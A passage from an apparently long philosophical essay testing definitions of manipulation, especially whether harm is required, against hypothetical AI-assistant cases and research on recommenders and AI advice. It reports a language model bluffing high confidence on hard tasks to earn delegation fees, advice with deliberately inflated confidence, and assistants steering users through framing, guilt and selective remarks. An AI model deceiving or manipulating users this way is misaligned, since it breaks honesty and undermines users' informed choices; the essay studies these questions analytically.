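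With a longer menu, the remark can harm Helen compared with honest advice. Say the menu also has a soup that gives her 3.4 now and has no later downside. If nobody says anything, she still orders the cake, whose appeal is 3.5. After the honest explanation, the cake's appeal is 2, so she orders the soup and gets 3.4. After the remark, she orders the salad and gets 3. The remark benefits her by 2 compared with silence and harms her by 0.4 compared with honest advice. Someone who wants to keep the harm condition could say that manipulation usually does harm compared with good advice. That would cover the menu with the soup, but not the original one, where the advice and the remark lead to the same dinner.

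Comparing Paul with how he would have fared without the assistant can also miss harm. Suppose a rival delivery app would have sent him the same remark about the cake five minutes later. He would still have eaten the cake without the assistant, so by this comparison the assistant did him no harm. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have done so. Their solution is to compare outcomes only along some causal paths. Eve did not in fact rob Bob, so they hold that fixed and ask how he would have fared if Alice had not robbed him either. In the same way, the assistant's remark leaves Paul 4 worse off than he would have been if the assistant and the rival app had both stayed silent.

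But someone has to decide which paths count. Richens and colleagues give two cases with the same causal structure. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents another thief from stealing $2. In the other, someone painlessly shoots a captive whose captor is about to torture him to death. They think the thief harms Bob but the shooter, in the sense that matters, does not harm the captive. So they restrict the paths for the thief and not for the shooter.

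Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (*A Causal Analysis of Harm*, 2022) use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms a person if they end up below that level and the action caused this outcome rather than a better one. If Helen's default level is 3, the remark does not harm her. If the level is 3.4, because a well-advised customer would have had the soup, the remark does harm her. Richens and colleagues object that this account counts mere failures to help as harm, though they proposed the rival definition and so are not neutral. Either way, somebody has to decide what Helen could expect from the assistant.

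### The "natural shifts" baseline

It is hard to say what doing nothing would mean for software that decides what people see every day. One simple baseline is the user's initial state, so that any large change counts as harm. But Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) note in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that people change and learn without anyone manipulating them, so they also use the way a user's preferences would change "naturally". Ideally, these natural preferences are the ones someone would develop if they could see and take in all the available content and had full control over what they consumed. Nobody has data on such people, so the researchers approximate the ideal with a recommender that picks items at random. They then compare how much the user values the real system's chosen items under the preferences it produced with how much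 the user would have valued the same items under the natural preferences, and treat a large gap as a warning sign.

They tested this on simulated users, in an environment where manipulating preferences would increase engagement. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, but its choices scored −1.09 when judged by users' natural preferences. When the training also rewarded choices that users' initial and natural preferences would favour, the engagement score was about 30% lower, at 5.28, but the natural-preference score rose to 4.57.

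One can make the same comparison for the restaurant by treating the added appeal as a change in preferences. Helen values her salad at 4 after the remark and would have valued it at 3 without the remark, a gap of 1. Paul values his cake at 3.5 instead of 2.5, also a gap of 1. The measure treats the two cases alike because it depends only on how much the remark changed each person's preferences, not on whether the change did any good. It also doesn't distinguish a manipulative remark from a reason. If the assistant had instead raised the salad's appeal to 4 by truthfully telling Helen that it would keep her full until bedtime, the gap would still have been 1.

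Carroll and colleagues aim to flag changes that differ from ones they trust, not to measure harm, and they accept that some of the flagged changes will be harmless. In 2024, they added that an AI system that serves only natural preferences gives up the chance to help people improve them. This is a real drawback for someone like Helen, who would naturally go on eating cake.

### When the average user gains

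A developer usually knows more about the average effect of a remark than about its effect on Helen. Suppose the remark about the salad makes 90% of users better off by 2 and the other 10% worse off by 3. That 10% might be underweight people for whom the cake has no later downside, so it is worth 6 to them and the salad only 3. They might also be so sensitive to what others do that the remark still gets them to choose the salad. The average gain is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, so the remark is good for users on average even though it harms one in ten.

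If a harm condition applies to each person separately, the assistant manipulates only a tenth of its users, even though it says the same thing to all of them. If the condition applies to the remark in general, the answer depends on what "likely to harm" means. If it means that the remark harms the average user, or that it harms most users, the remark is not manipulation, because the average user and most users gain. If a 10% risk of harm is enough, the remark is manipulation even when the assistant says it to Helen.

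Richens and colleagues prove that the average gain over the default always equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm, which here is 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5. A system that maximises average utility therefore gives harm no extra weight, since a unit of benefit to one person offsets a unit of harm to another.

They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%. The mild treatment harms nobody, because every patient who dies after it would have died without it. The risky one harms the 10% of patients it kills who would have recovered without it. A trial that only counts recoveries cannot detect this difference, which requires a causal model of how each treatment works. Average results from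 a test of an assistant's wording can hide harm in the same way.

Their remedy is to give harm extra weight. An agent with harm aversion λ counts each unit of expected harm 1 + λ times. For the remark about the salad, the benefit of 1.8 still outweighs the harm of 0.3 × (1 + λ) when λ is below 5.

This makes an AI system more careful about whom it manipulates, but does not stop it from manipulating. If the assistant can recognise its underweight users and stops making the remark to them, the expected harm falls to zero and the average gain rises from 1.5 to 1.8. Even an extremely harm-averse assistant would then keep making the remark to everyone else. If only outcome harm matters, the best assistant may be one that manipulates only the people it won't harm.

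*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) reports an experiment in which misleading people helped them on average. Participants answered two-choice questions, such as which of two cities a photograph showed or whether an online comment was sarcastic. They then saw advice with a confidence level and could revise their answer. The advice was right about 80% of the time, but participants ignored it about half the time.

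The researchers fitted a model of how people respond to advice and used it to choose how to distort the advice's stated confidence. The distortion never changed which answer the advice recommended, but it made the advice look more certain than it was. With one illustrative setting of their formula (α = 1 and β = 1), advice that was 60% likely to be right would be shown as 80% likely. They report that the overstated confidence improved people's final accuracy and confidence. They agree that the AI can mislead the user in these experiments, and say the method is not suitable for practical use.

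A definition that requires the participants to end up worse off would miss this case, since on average they did better. But the distortion also made the wrong fifth of the advice look more certain. Participants earned more for confident correct answers and less for confident wrong ones, so someone who followed inflated bad advice could lose money by it. (The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, which the researchers used as a stand-in for a model, so the experiment is better evidence about how people treat stated confidence than about any particular AI system.)

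### Measuring exploitation as lost welfare

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a setting where overstated confidence does much more damage, largely because the paper makes different assumptions about the user. An AI agent earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. The agent privately knows whether each task is easy (an 85% chance of success in the experiments) or hard (15%), and it reports high or low confidence. The user can delegate the task or do it herself, which takes more effort but always works. In the experiments, delegation is worth it only if the chance of success is above 60%. Some agents report honestly, while others report whatever earns the most fees over two rounds, and the user doesn't know which kind she has.

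They put a language model, gpt-oss-120b, in the position of the fee-seeking agent and told it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks. They then calculated what this behaviour would cost users. The user in these calculations is a formula and not a person. They compared three payoffs:

- the payoff with a perfectly honest agent (*honest*);
- the payoff of a user who knows how often the agent bluffs and responds as well as possible (*sophisticated*);
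- the payoff of a user who takes every report at face value (*naive*).

The naive user's total loss is *honest* minus *naive*. Part of it is information destruction, *honest* minus *sophisticated*, which no user can recover because the reports no longer carry the information. The rest is exploitation, *sophisticated* minus *naive*, which the user could avoid by knowing the agent's habits. The naive user lost 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Information destruction made up 71% of that loss, or about 48 percentage points, and exploitation made up the other 20 or so.

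This is a clear way to measure the harm from manipulation, but it gives a strange result for Helen. She gets 3 whether she receives honest advice or takes the remark at face value, so her total loss is zero. If she knew that the remark was only a push and ignored it, but still counted later costs at half, she would order the cake and get 1. Information destruction is therefore 3 − 1 = 2, and exploitation is 1 − 3 = −2 because seeing through the manipulation would leave her worse off. Paul gets 3 with honest advice, 3 if he ignores the remark and −1 if he follows it, so for him exploitation is 4 and information destruction is zero.

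Arghal and colleagues prove that exploitation cannot be negative if the user's beliefs about the agents she may face are correct. The proof assumes that she is rational, meaning that she updates her beliefs by the laws of probability and then makes the choice with the best expected payoff for that round. They also prove that no way of reporting leaves any user better off than honest reporting leaves a rational one, so within the game a misleading report cannot help a rational user. But Helen isn't rational in this sense, and apparently neither were the people who did better when the advice overstated its confidence.

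Now suppose the user in the game distrusts AI and subtracts 30 points from any confidence the agent states. On an easy task, she treats an honest report of 85% as 55% and does the work herself when she should delegate it. If the agent could claim 95%, she would treat it as 65% and delegate. If a completed task is worth 1, she would gain 0.25, so a measure based on lost welfare would record the false claim as an improvement.

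A measure of lost welfare doesn't count false claims. Arghal and colleagues report those separately, in the 56% figure, which counts bluffs whether or not they harmed the user. That figure is closer to a process measure, and it would be the same if the bluffs had benefited her.

### Counting lost autonomy as a harm

The obvious repair is to include damage to the person's decision-making in the calculation. El-Sayed and colleagues call this damage process harm and hold that manipulation always involves it. Suppose an influence that bypasses someone's reasoning does them *a* units of this damage, on the same scale as the cake and the salad. Helen's overall change is then 2 − *a*, so the remark harms her only if *a* is greater than 2. Paul's change is −4 − *a*, so the remark harms him whatever *a* is.

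Suppose *a* is a fixed, moderate amount, such as 2. The condition still misses the cases in which manipulation helps most. Among users who count later costs at half and change their order because of the remark, those whose cake would have cost less than 5 gain less than 2. The remark harms them overall, so the condition counts them as manipulated. It doesn't count those whose cake would have cost more than 5, because they gain more than 2. Yet the assistant told all of them the same thing, and it affected their reasoning in the same way. It is odd that a bigger health benefit should stop the remark from being manipulation, though it might well make it more excusable.

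Suppose instead that *a* is always larger than any benefit. Then every influence that meets the process condition also does harm, so adding the harm condition doesn't change which cases the definition covers. This is the redundancy problem.

Making *a* that large also has an implausible consequence. In THE SURGEON, the framing leads the patient to accept an operation that may give him extra years of life. The framing harms him overall only if *a* is worth more than those years. If it is, he would have been better off hearing the odds in other words, refusing the operation and dying sooner. A few people may believe that, but it is much harder to believe than the claim that the framing was manipulative.

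One could let *a* vary with the severity of the influence, so that it is small for a slight emphasis and large for sustained pressure. This is more plausible than a single number. But a slight influence can produce a very large benefit, as the choice between two true sentences does in THE SURGEON, so the condition would still miss some helpful cases. Someone would also have to decide how much autonomy a year of life is worth.

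London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, object to this kind of weighing in general. They argue that using a single utility function assumes that every aspect of a person's life fits on one scale and that there is nothing wrong in principle with trading any aspect against the others, which some Kantian views reject. London and Heidari prefer to represent a person's freedom separately, as the set of things the person is actually able to do and be, given their resources and abilities. This avoids having to choose *a*, but the set alone wouldn't reflect what happened to Helen. She could still have ordered any dish at the same price, but the remark affected how she chose among them. London and Heidari treat deception and unjustified paternalism as distinct moral failures and do not try to derive them from a total of benefits and harms.

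A defender of the harm condition might reply that an influence only has to harm the person in some respect, not overall. Then any *a* above zero is enough, so the remark harms Helen even though she is better off on balance, and nobody has to compare autonomy with health. This is probably the most reasonable version of the repair, but it makes the harm condition redundant again, because damage to someone's reasoning is by assumption a harm in one respect. The condition could still help explain why the process matters, but would no longer help decide which cases are manipulation.

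If *a* could be zero, the harm condition would exclude some cases that meet the process condition. Suppose Helen had told the assistant to steer her toward salads with whatever wording works. The remark would then arguably bypass her reasoning without taking anything from her, so it would meet the process condition but not the harm condition. But her consent makes the difference here, and a definition can mention consent directly, without asking whether the salad was good for her.

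## Philosophical definitions that do not ask about harm

Most of the definitions that Noggle collects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leave out the person's welfare, so a good result does not rule out manipulation. Several of them still do not cover all four cases, either because the influence is open or because it is unclear whether people who make the better choice have reasoned badly.

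### Bypassing reason

Bypassing reason means influencing people without engaging their capacity to weigh reasons. Influence that does this completely is rare. A common example is a subliminal advert that makes people drink Coke without noticing why, though real subliminal adverts probably do not work like that. Moti Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) borrows another example from Alfred Mele, in which a dean hires psychologists to brainwash a lecturer into working harder. The people in the four cases all consider their options, however briefly, and choose one. If manipulation has to bypass reason completely, nobody manipulates them, and nagging and guilt trips are not manipulation either.

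Gorin adds that manipulators often rely on people's ability to reason. In one of his examples, a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. The voters infer that he is like them and take this as a reason to vote for him. Quoting Scripture would not win them over if they could not make that inference.

Joseph Raz's definition, in *The Morality of Freedom*, is less demanding. He writes that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". All four cases meet the condition about options. The user of THE MENU, for example, could have ordered anything at the same price. It is less clear what counts as perverting a decision. If every non-rational influence counts, all four assistants manipulate people, including the one that lists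 a kettle first because people tend to take the first item, but a great deal of ordinary, innocent influence is then manipulation too.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision. They call the resulting damage an "autonomy harm", a kind of process harm, and their definition does not mention health, money or any other outcome.

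THE SURGEON fits this definition best. The patient knows that the assistant gave him a survival rate, but he probably doesn't know that he would have refused the operation if he had heard the death rate, and he could not easily work this out. THE EQUAL OPTIONS is similar, since few people realise that they took the first item because it was first. In THE MENU, the user may not notice the effect of the remark at the time, but she could work it out with a little thought, since most people know that restaurants mention popular dishes to sell them.

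THE COACH doesn't fit, because the pressure is open. In a similar example from Barnhill, Mike thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter Janice, who has booked a trip there. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) uses this example to argue that manipulation can be open. Klenk considers the reply that Mike does Janice no clear harm and so perhaps does not manipulate her at all. This reply would defend the definition by adding a harm condition that it lacks. Klenk answers with an example from Gorin in which the harm is obvious. A man competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drinking, and makes no secret of what he wants. She relapses and loses the promotion.

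Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators only need to hide their intentions. Gregory Whitfield holds the weaker view that they act in a way that leaves them able to deny their intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the counterexample of a teenager who nags for a new phone and obviously wants one. The fitness assistant's purpose in THE COACH is just as obvious, though it would not be if the assistant were really trying to get the user to spend more time in the app.

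The assistant's exaggeration may still make THE COACH partly covert, but guilt can influence even people who recognise the tactic. Klenk describes a marketing expert who fully understands why adverts for baby products appear on her screen as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She does her best to ignore them but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

Klenk mainly objects that Susser and colleagues require the influence to stay hidden. Suppose the patient in THE SURGEON had read an article about framing the evening before and noticed what the assistant was doing. The assistant would have said the same sentence for the same purpose, but on this definition it would not have manipulated him. Klenk thinks that whether someone acts manipulatively should depend on what they do, not on whether the other person notices. He also worries that the definition suggests governments could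 get rid of manipulation by educating the public. Defining manipulation as an *attempt* at hidden influence would meet his main objection, but Susser and colleagues explicitly reject this. A harm condition has a similar defect, since only one of Helen and Paul would count as manipulated although the assistant treated them alike.

### Does helpful wording make someone's reasoning worse?

Some philosophers think that manipulation interferes with how people respond to reasons. Jason Hanna (2015) suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of nonrational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". The wording in THE SURGEON is a nonrational means, since "90% survive" and "10% die" contain the same information. But it is not obvious that the wording made the patient's deliberation worse, since he would have turned down the better treatment if he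 had heard the death rate.

In one of Gorin's two medical cases, a ninety-year-old woman insists on a treatment that her doctor thinks would be wasted on her. He tells her that 10% of patients die from it, rather than that 90% survive, and she decides against it. She believes that no treatment that might extend her life is futile, so her decision is wrong by her own values. In the other case, a severely depressed patient struggles to make a decision that agrees with her considered judgement, so her doctor words the information in a way that gets her to make it. Gorin says that the wording substitutes for the patient's rational capacities, which her depression has weakened. He still thinks that the doctor manipulates her, though he doesn't think the doctor acts wrongly.

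In good deliberation, the choice plausibly depends on the reasons for it. The patient's choice in THE SURGEON didn't, since the same wording might also have led him to accept a worse operation. The wording did improve his deliberation if deliberation is good whenever it leads to the choice that the person has most reason to make. But that standard seems too generous, because someone who tossed a coin and got the better treatment would then have deliberated well.

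However, whether something is "for the worse" depends on what it is compared with. If the assistant had given only the death rate, the patient's choice would have depended on the wording just as much. If it had given both figures and explained that they are equivalent, his choice would probably have depended on the wording less. So his deliberation was worse than it would have been with a good explanation, but no worse than with the opposite wording.

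Massimo Renzo's (2025) account is better suited to helpful manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, in order to make them fall short. People can fall short by not doing what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. So a person can be manipulated even if they make the right choice. The account seems to cover THE MENU, in which the user orders the healthier dish because other people order it.

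THE SURGEON is harder to fit into Renzo's account. The patient accepts the operation because he will probably survive it, which is true and a good reason. One would have to say either that the wording led him to give this reason too much weight, or that the wording itself, which isn't a reason, made the difference. The assistant's aim is also a difficulty, because it wants the patient to have the operation and would be just as satisfied if he agreed for the best possible reasons. If manipulators must aim to make people reason badly, most apparent cases of benevolent manipulation are not manipulation. For Renzo's account to cover the case, it is enough that the assistant knowingly relies on bad reasoning.

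In the 2018 essay *Paternalistic Manipulation*, Gorin describes manipulation as a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". An influence tracks reasons if it would have been different had the reasons been different. Suppose the medical assistant uses encouraging words only about operations that are good for the patient and discouraging words about the rest. What the assistant says then tracks the reasons quite well, but the patient's response does not. The assistant therefore manipulates him if the definition applies to his response, but not if it applies to what the assistant says. Judging by the essay's title, Gorin presumably thinks that people can manipulate others for their own good.

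All three accounts also need a view about which reasons count. In THE MENU, the user has reason to order the fish for her health and something else for enjoyment. The remark steered her toward the dish she had most reason to order if her long-term health matters more, and away from it if what she wants this evening matters more.

### Trickery and mistakes

Noggle (1996) compares manipulation to deception. A deceiver tries to give someone a false belief, and a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, by dwelling on something that matters little to the choice. For Noggle, the relevant ideals are the manipulator's own, just as lying depends on what the liar believes to be true.

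In THE COACH the guilt is out of proportion to one missed run, so by most people's standards the assistant gives the runner a faulty emotion. On the 1996 account, though, the assistant manipulates the runner only if it regards the guilt as excessive itself, and it is hard to know what that would mean for software. The question of whose standards count also arises with people. Mike believes that Janice *ought* to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents. By his own standards he is giving her an appropriate emotion, so on the 1996 account he isn't manipulating her. Hanna prefers objective ideals, and by those he probably is. Barnhill thinks that ordinary usage of the word "manipulation" is inconsistent on this point.

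Gorin objects that Noggle's 1996 account overlooks manipulators who want people to do what they have good reason to do. This is only partly right, because Noggle's definition is about states of mind, and a remark that draws someone's attention to the wrong thing can still lead her to eat well. Klenk puts the objection better in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, an undated preprint. A cafeteria manager who places the salad at eye level wants students to eat salad. If their attention falls short of some ideal, the manager accepts that as a side effect. Klenk adds that a manager who wanted students to choose badly would seem neither more nor less manipulative than one who wanted them to eat salad. So the attempt to make people fall short can't be what makes placing the salad there manipulative.

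In his 2025 book, Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. This appears to avoid Klenk's objection, since influence can work through a mistake whatever the influencer wants. The mistake can be a faulty state of mind, which trickery produces, or acting against one's own better judgement (*akrasia*), which pressure produces.

Noggle's account gives an odd result for THE COACH. If the runner still thinks that he should stick to his plan, then staying at home would be the akratic choice, and the assistant's pressure stops him from making it. The assistant still manipulates him on this account, but only because the guilt is excessive. If it had put the same amount of pressure on him without exaggerating, by nagging him every five minutes, the account seems to imply that it would not have manipulated him. One could reply that in the fourth week he has changed his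 mind and thinks it best to skip the run, in which case the pressure leads him to act against his judgement. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book on manipulation, questions whether manipulative pressure works through akrasia in general.

In THE SURGEON, it is unclear what mistake the patient makes, since his belief is true and his choice is good. His mistake, if he makes one, is letting the wording decide. But some researchers on framing deny that being moved by wording has to be an error, and if they are right, the assistant does not induce a mistake. A mistake is also hard to find in THE EQUAL OPTIONS, because the buyer had to choose one of the kettles somehow.

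### Pressure

Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a doctor who intimidates a patient as exerting pressure that falls short of coercion. Their account easily covers THE COACH, since guilt makes not running unpleasant. It doesn't cover THE SURGEON or THE EQUAL OPTIONS, and in THE MENU only someone who feels awkward about ordering differently from other customers would feel pressure. Most philosophers who discuss pressure treat it as one form of manipulation among several, so these gaps are a weaker objection than they seem.

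In 1978, Joel Rudinow published one of the earliest analyses of manipulation to combine pressure and deception. He first proposed that manipulators use deception or pressure, or play on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when it is directed at a weakness that will make the person unable to resist, so in his final version a manipulator either deceives people or plays on a supposed weakness of theirs. If ordinary human tendencies count as weaknesses, all four assistants play on weaknesses, because they use people's tendencies to follow others, respond to wording, feel guilty and take the first item. The definition doesn't explain what deceiving people and playing on their weaknesses have in common that makes both manipulation.

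### Carelessness

Gorin claims that people can manipulate others by giving them only good reasons. Suppose you plan to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months, and you spend those months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments so that she will believe the lie. Then you have to leave the country, so you never tell it. Your friend has made better decisions because of you, and she had good reason to trust what you said. If she later reads about the plan in your diary, she may still reasonably conclude that you were manipulating her.

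Gorin's explanation starts from Claudia Mills's observation that manipulators treat reasons as levers and care only whether they work. Mills concluded that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin points out that a good reason may work better, in which case a manipulator will use it.

Klenk builds his definition on a similar idea. In *(Online) Manipulation* he holds that someone acts manipulatively toward a person if and only if:

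1. they aim for the person to do, think or feel something by means of some method; and
2. they disregard whether that method reveals to the person whatever reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The manipulator thinks, perhaps unconsciously, "I want you to do this, and I would have used this method even if it didn't show you your reasons." This does not require ill will. Klenk says that some manipulators care whether the person has good reasons but don't care about showing the person those reasons, and he mentions parents and the designers of nudges.

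The definition therefore covers benevolent manipulation more easily than any of the others. If the assistant in THE MENU mentions other customers because the remark works, it manipulates the user, even if the fish is good for her. The assistant in THE SURGEON tells the patient something relevant, but it manipulates him too, because it chose the wording for its effect. It would not have manipulated him if it had chosen the same words because it expected patients to understand them better. THE COACH also meets both conditions. So does THE EQUAL OPTIONS, although there is no reason to prefer one kettle and therefore none to reveal. If the assistant had listed the kettles in random order, it would not have been aiming for any effect and would not have manipulated the buyer.

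The idea of disregard also suits software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases some behaviour, such as voting for a candidate or buying a product. The algorithm doesn't check whether the version it keeps tells people anything useful, and that would still be true if the behaviour were healthy eating. Applying the idea this way still requires accepting that the algorithm has an aim. Some philosophers reply that software manipulates only in a looser sense, and another option is to ask whether the designers were careless.

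In the preprint, Klenk gives a different version. Someone manipulates unless two conditions both hold: their method reveals reasons, and they would have chosen another method if it had not. Taken literally, this makes a well-meant explanation that nobody understands manipulative, which the published definition does not. But it suggests a test for manipulation. Klenk thinks that such conditionals are suitable for causal modelling. With software, one could, for instance, replace an informative message with an empty one that works equally well and see whether the system goes back to explaining.

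Klenk's account is broad enough to imply that parents often manipulate small children, that lovers manipulate each other, and that some coercion is manipulation. He accepts these implications because he uses "manipulation" as a neutral word and leaves open which manipulation is wrong.

### Barnhill's self-interest clause

Barnhill (2014) comes closer to requiring harm than the other philosophers. On this definition, a manipulator directly influences someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for them. She must also fall short in a way that is "typically not in her self-interest" or likely not to be in her self-interest in the present context.

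The word "typically" makes an influence's general tendency matter, and not just its effect this time. Excessive guilt usually serves the interests of whoever causes it. So the assistant in THE COACH can manipulate the runner on a day when running does him good, and Mike can manipulate Janice even if she loses nothing by staying at home. The second half of the clause covers usually harmless influences that are likely to do harm in a particular case, such as the remark that steered Paul, who is diabetic, toward the cake.

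In THE MENU the result depends on how one describes the influence. Following what other customers do is usually harmless, because popular dishes tend to be good. Following what a *seller* says other customers do is riskier, because sellers may have their own reasons for promoting a dish. Both descriptions are accurate. The same is true of THE SURGEON, where one can look at how wording affects people in general or how it affects patients whose medical adviser wants them to recover. An AI developer could use this freedom to its advantage by looking only at remarks by this particular assistant. Because the assistant recommends healthy food to everyone, falling for its remarks is typically in people's interest.

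Someone could defend the clause by arguing that the broad description is right, because people who give in to excessive guilt or misleading emphasis become easier to exploit. The definition would then cover most benevolent manipulation again. But the clause would no longer depend much on what happens to the individual, and it would do little to distinguish Barnhill's account from Noggle's.

Klenk's preprint describes Barnhill as holding that manipulation must hurt the person's self-interest, which is stronger than what she wrote. He objects that manipulation can have good results, as when a politician who cares nothing for the environment wins votes with good arguments for protecting it. This is a problem for a strict harm condition but less of one for Barnhill, since manipulation can have a good result on one occasion and still tend to have bad ones.

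Political cases are harder for her definition. Gregory Whitfield, in *On the concept of political manipulation* (2020), says that it is not concerned with political contexts. A chatbot might frighten someone with nothing personal at stake into signing a petition about facial recognition by the police. Robert Goodin's 1980 test asks whether the influence is deceptive and whether it goes against people's presumed will, rather than their interests. This helps with the petition but not with THE COACH, because the runner's presumed will is arguably to keep running.

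### Do these definitions take in too much?

People who want a harm condition can point out that definitions without one tend to include influence that nobody minds, such as dressing up for an interview or, in Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's example, a graphic smoking warning. Moral appeals raise the same problem, since asking a bully to imagine being bullied appeals at least partly to feeling.

One reply is to widen reason to include emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this leaves open which emotional appeals are manipulative, which was more or less the original question. Noggle's 1996 account offers a better answer. Smoking is dangerous, and someone who knows the figures but isn't worried at all may feel less fear than he should. A picture that brings his fear into line with the danger corrects a faulty emotion.

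A harm condition would also classify the smoking warning as not manipulative, though for a different reason. It would, however, exclude some cases that do seem manipulative. A warning label falsely claiming that a single cigarette takes ten years off your life might save many lives, but most people would probably call it manipulative. The harm condition does not explain the interview case either. An employer who hires a worse candidate because of a good suit may lose money, yet it still seems strange to say that the candidate manipulated anyone. A more natural explanation is that employers expect applicants to dress up and allow for it.

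Testimony is a harder test for accounts that treat any influence other than giving reasons as suspect. People believe most of what they know because somebody told them. If a doctor says "I'd have the operation" and her patient trusts her, he hasn't weighed the medical evidence, but relying on her is reasonable because an honest expert's opinion is itself evidence. *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy* (Dowding and Oprea 2024) uses two conditions to tell manipulative influence from other influence. One is what it calls testimonial honesty, and the other is that the reason must be suitable. In THE SURGEON every statement is true, so a test of honesty would have to cover the choice of wording as well as the facts.

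Mental shortcuts raise a similar issue. Dowding and Oprea complain that many philosophical accounts don't allow for how far real people fall short of the rational ideal. Weighing all the relevant reasons before ordering dinner would take too long. Choosing what most customers choose is a sensible shortcut for someone who doesn't know the restaurant, so the remark in THE MENU may give her a weak reason to order the fish. Sunstein has tried to allow for this. On his view, as quoted by Klenk, an action is manipulative to the extent that it does not *sufficiently* engage a person's capacity for reflection. Deciding about dinner calls for less reflection than deciding about surgery, so on this view the assistant in THE SURGEON is the more manipulative. Klenk objects that people often have good reason to think and act without reflecting.

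The use of a shortcut doesn't by itself show that an influence is manipulative, because the same shortcut can be reliable or misleading depending on who supplies the information. If the assistant mentions popularity whenever it would help a newcomer choose, it gives her evidence. If it mentions popularity only when most people order the dish it is promoting, the evidence is true but selective. These cases can be distinguished on an account like Klenk's, or on one that looks at whether the influence tracks reasons, but not on an account that counts any appeal to a shortcut as manipulative.

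### Cohen's view that there is no strict definition

Some philosophers doubt that manipulation has a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues that no set of conditions is both necessary and sufficient, and that influences are manipulation to the extent that they resemble clear examples of it. People who call something manipulation see the influencer as operating a person like a machine. Cohen lists six features that make this picture more apt:

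- the influencer intends to influence the person in this machine-like way;
- the influence works by "getting into the target's head";
- it exploits psychological vulnerabilities;
- it is not transparent;
- it has effects that the person does not want; and
- it differs from what one would expect in the situation.

None of these features is required, so harm has no special status. Unwanted effects make an influence more like manipulation, but an influence without them can still be manipulation. THE SURGEON is fairly close to the clear examples, because the influence is not transparent and patients don't expect a medical adviser to choose figures for their effect. THE COACH also has several of the features, though the assistant is open about its aim. THE MENU is further away, since customers expect restaurants to recommend dishes, and THE EQUAL OPTIONS is further still. Cohen thinks this scale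 has no sharp boundary.

Cohen also thinks that manipulation is not even typically bad. People constantly smooth over awkwardness and calm one another's insecurities by non-rational means, and he counts much of this as manipulation. On this view, the objection about breadth is much weaker, because we should expect some manipulation to be innocent. But his use of the word departs from ordinary usage, in which calling something manipulation is a criticism.

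Whitfield rejects this kind of scepticism, arguing against Sunstein that manipulation is a single concept that philosophers can define, at least in politics. Barnhill has since suggested (2022) that for many practical purposes people don't need to agree on a definition. They can name the feature of an influence that bothers them and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. This is easy in the four cases, where the feature is the choice of a true sentence for its effect, the excessive guilt or the use of list order. The approach is less useful for someone writing a rule or a test, who needs to know which features to include.

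### The accounts and the four cases

The verdicts below assume that each assistant chose its tactic because it works. They follow the most natural reading of each account, and "depends" marks cases where different readings give different results.

| Account | What makes an influence manipulation | THE MENU | THE SURGEON | THE COACH | THE EQUAL OPTIONS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete bypassing | It does not engage reason at all | No | No | No | No |
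| Raz, read broadly | A non-rational influence on a decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Susser and colleagues | The person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware | Doubtful, she could work it out | Probably | No, unless the exaggeration is enough | Probably |
| Hanna | Nonrational means make deliberation worse | Depends on the baseline | Depends on the baseline | Probably | Doubtful |
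| Gorin (2018) | It deliberately fails to track reasons | Depends on whose response must track them | Depends on whose response must track them | Probably | Doubtful, no reason favours either kettle |
| Renzo | It makes people fail to act on their reasons, or act for the wrong ones | Probably, if knowing reliance on this is enough | Doubtful, survival is a good reason | Probably, if knowing reliance on this is enough | Doubtful |
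| Noggle (1996) | An attempt to produce a faulty state of mind | Doubtful, the fault may be a side effect | Doubtful, the fault may be a side effect | Only if the influencer thinks the guilt excessive | Doubtful |
| Noggle (2025) | It works by inducing a mistake | Probably, misplaced attention | Depends on whether following the wording is a mistake | Yes, excessive guilt | Probably not |
| Faden, Beauchamp and King | Pressure short of coercion | Hardly | No | Yes | No |
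| Klenk (2022) | Disregard for whether the method reveals reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Barnhill | A faulty state of mind, typically or probably against self-interest | Depends on how one describes the influence | Depends on how one describes the influence | Probably | Probably not |
| Cohen | Resemblance to clear examples | Weak | Fairly strong | Fairly strong | Very weak |

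## Nudges and exploited biases that steer people toward better choices

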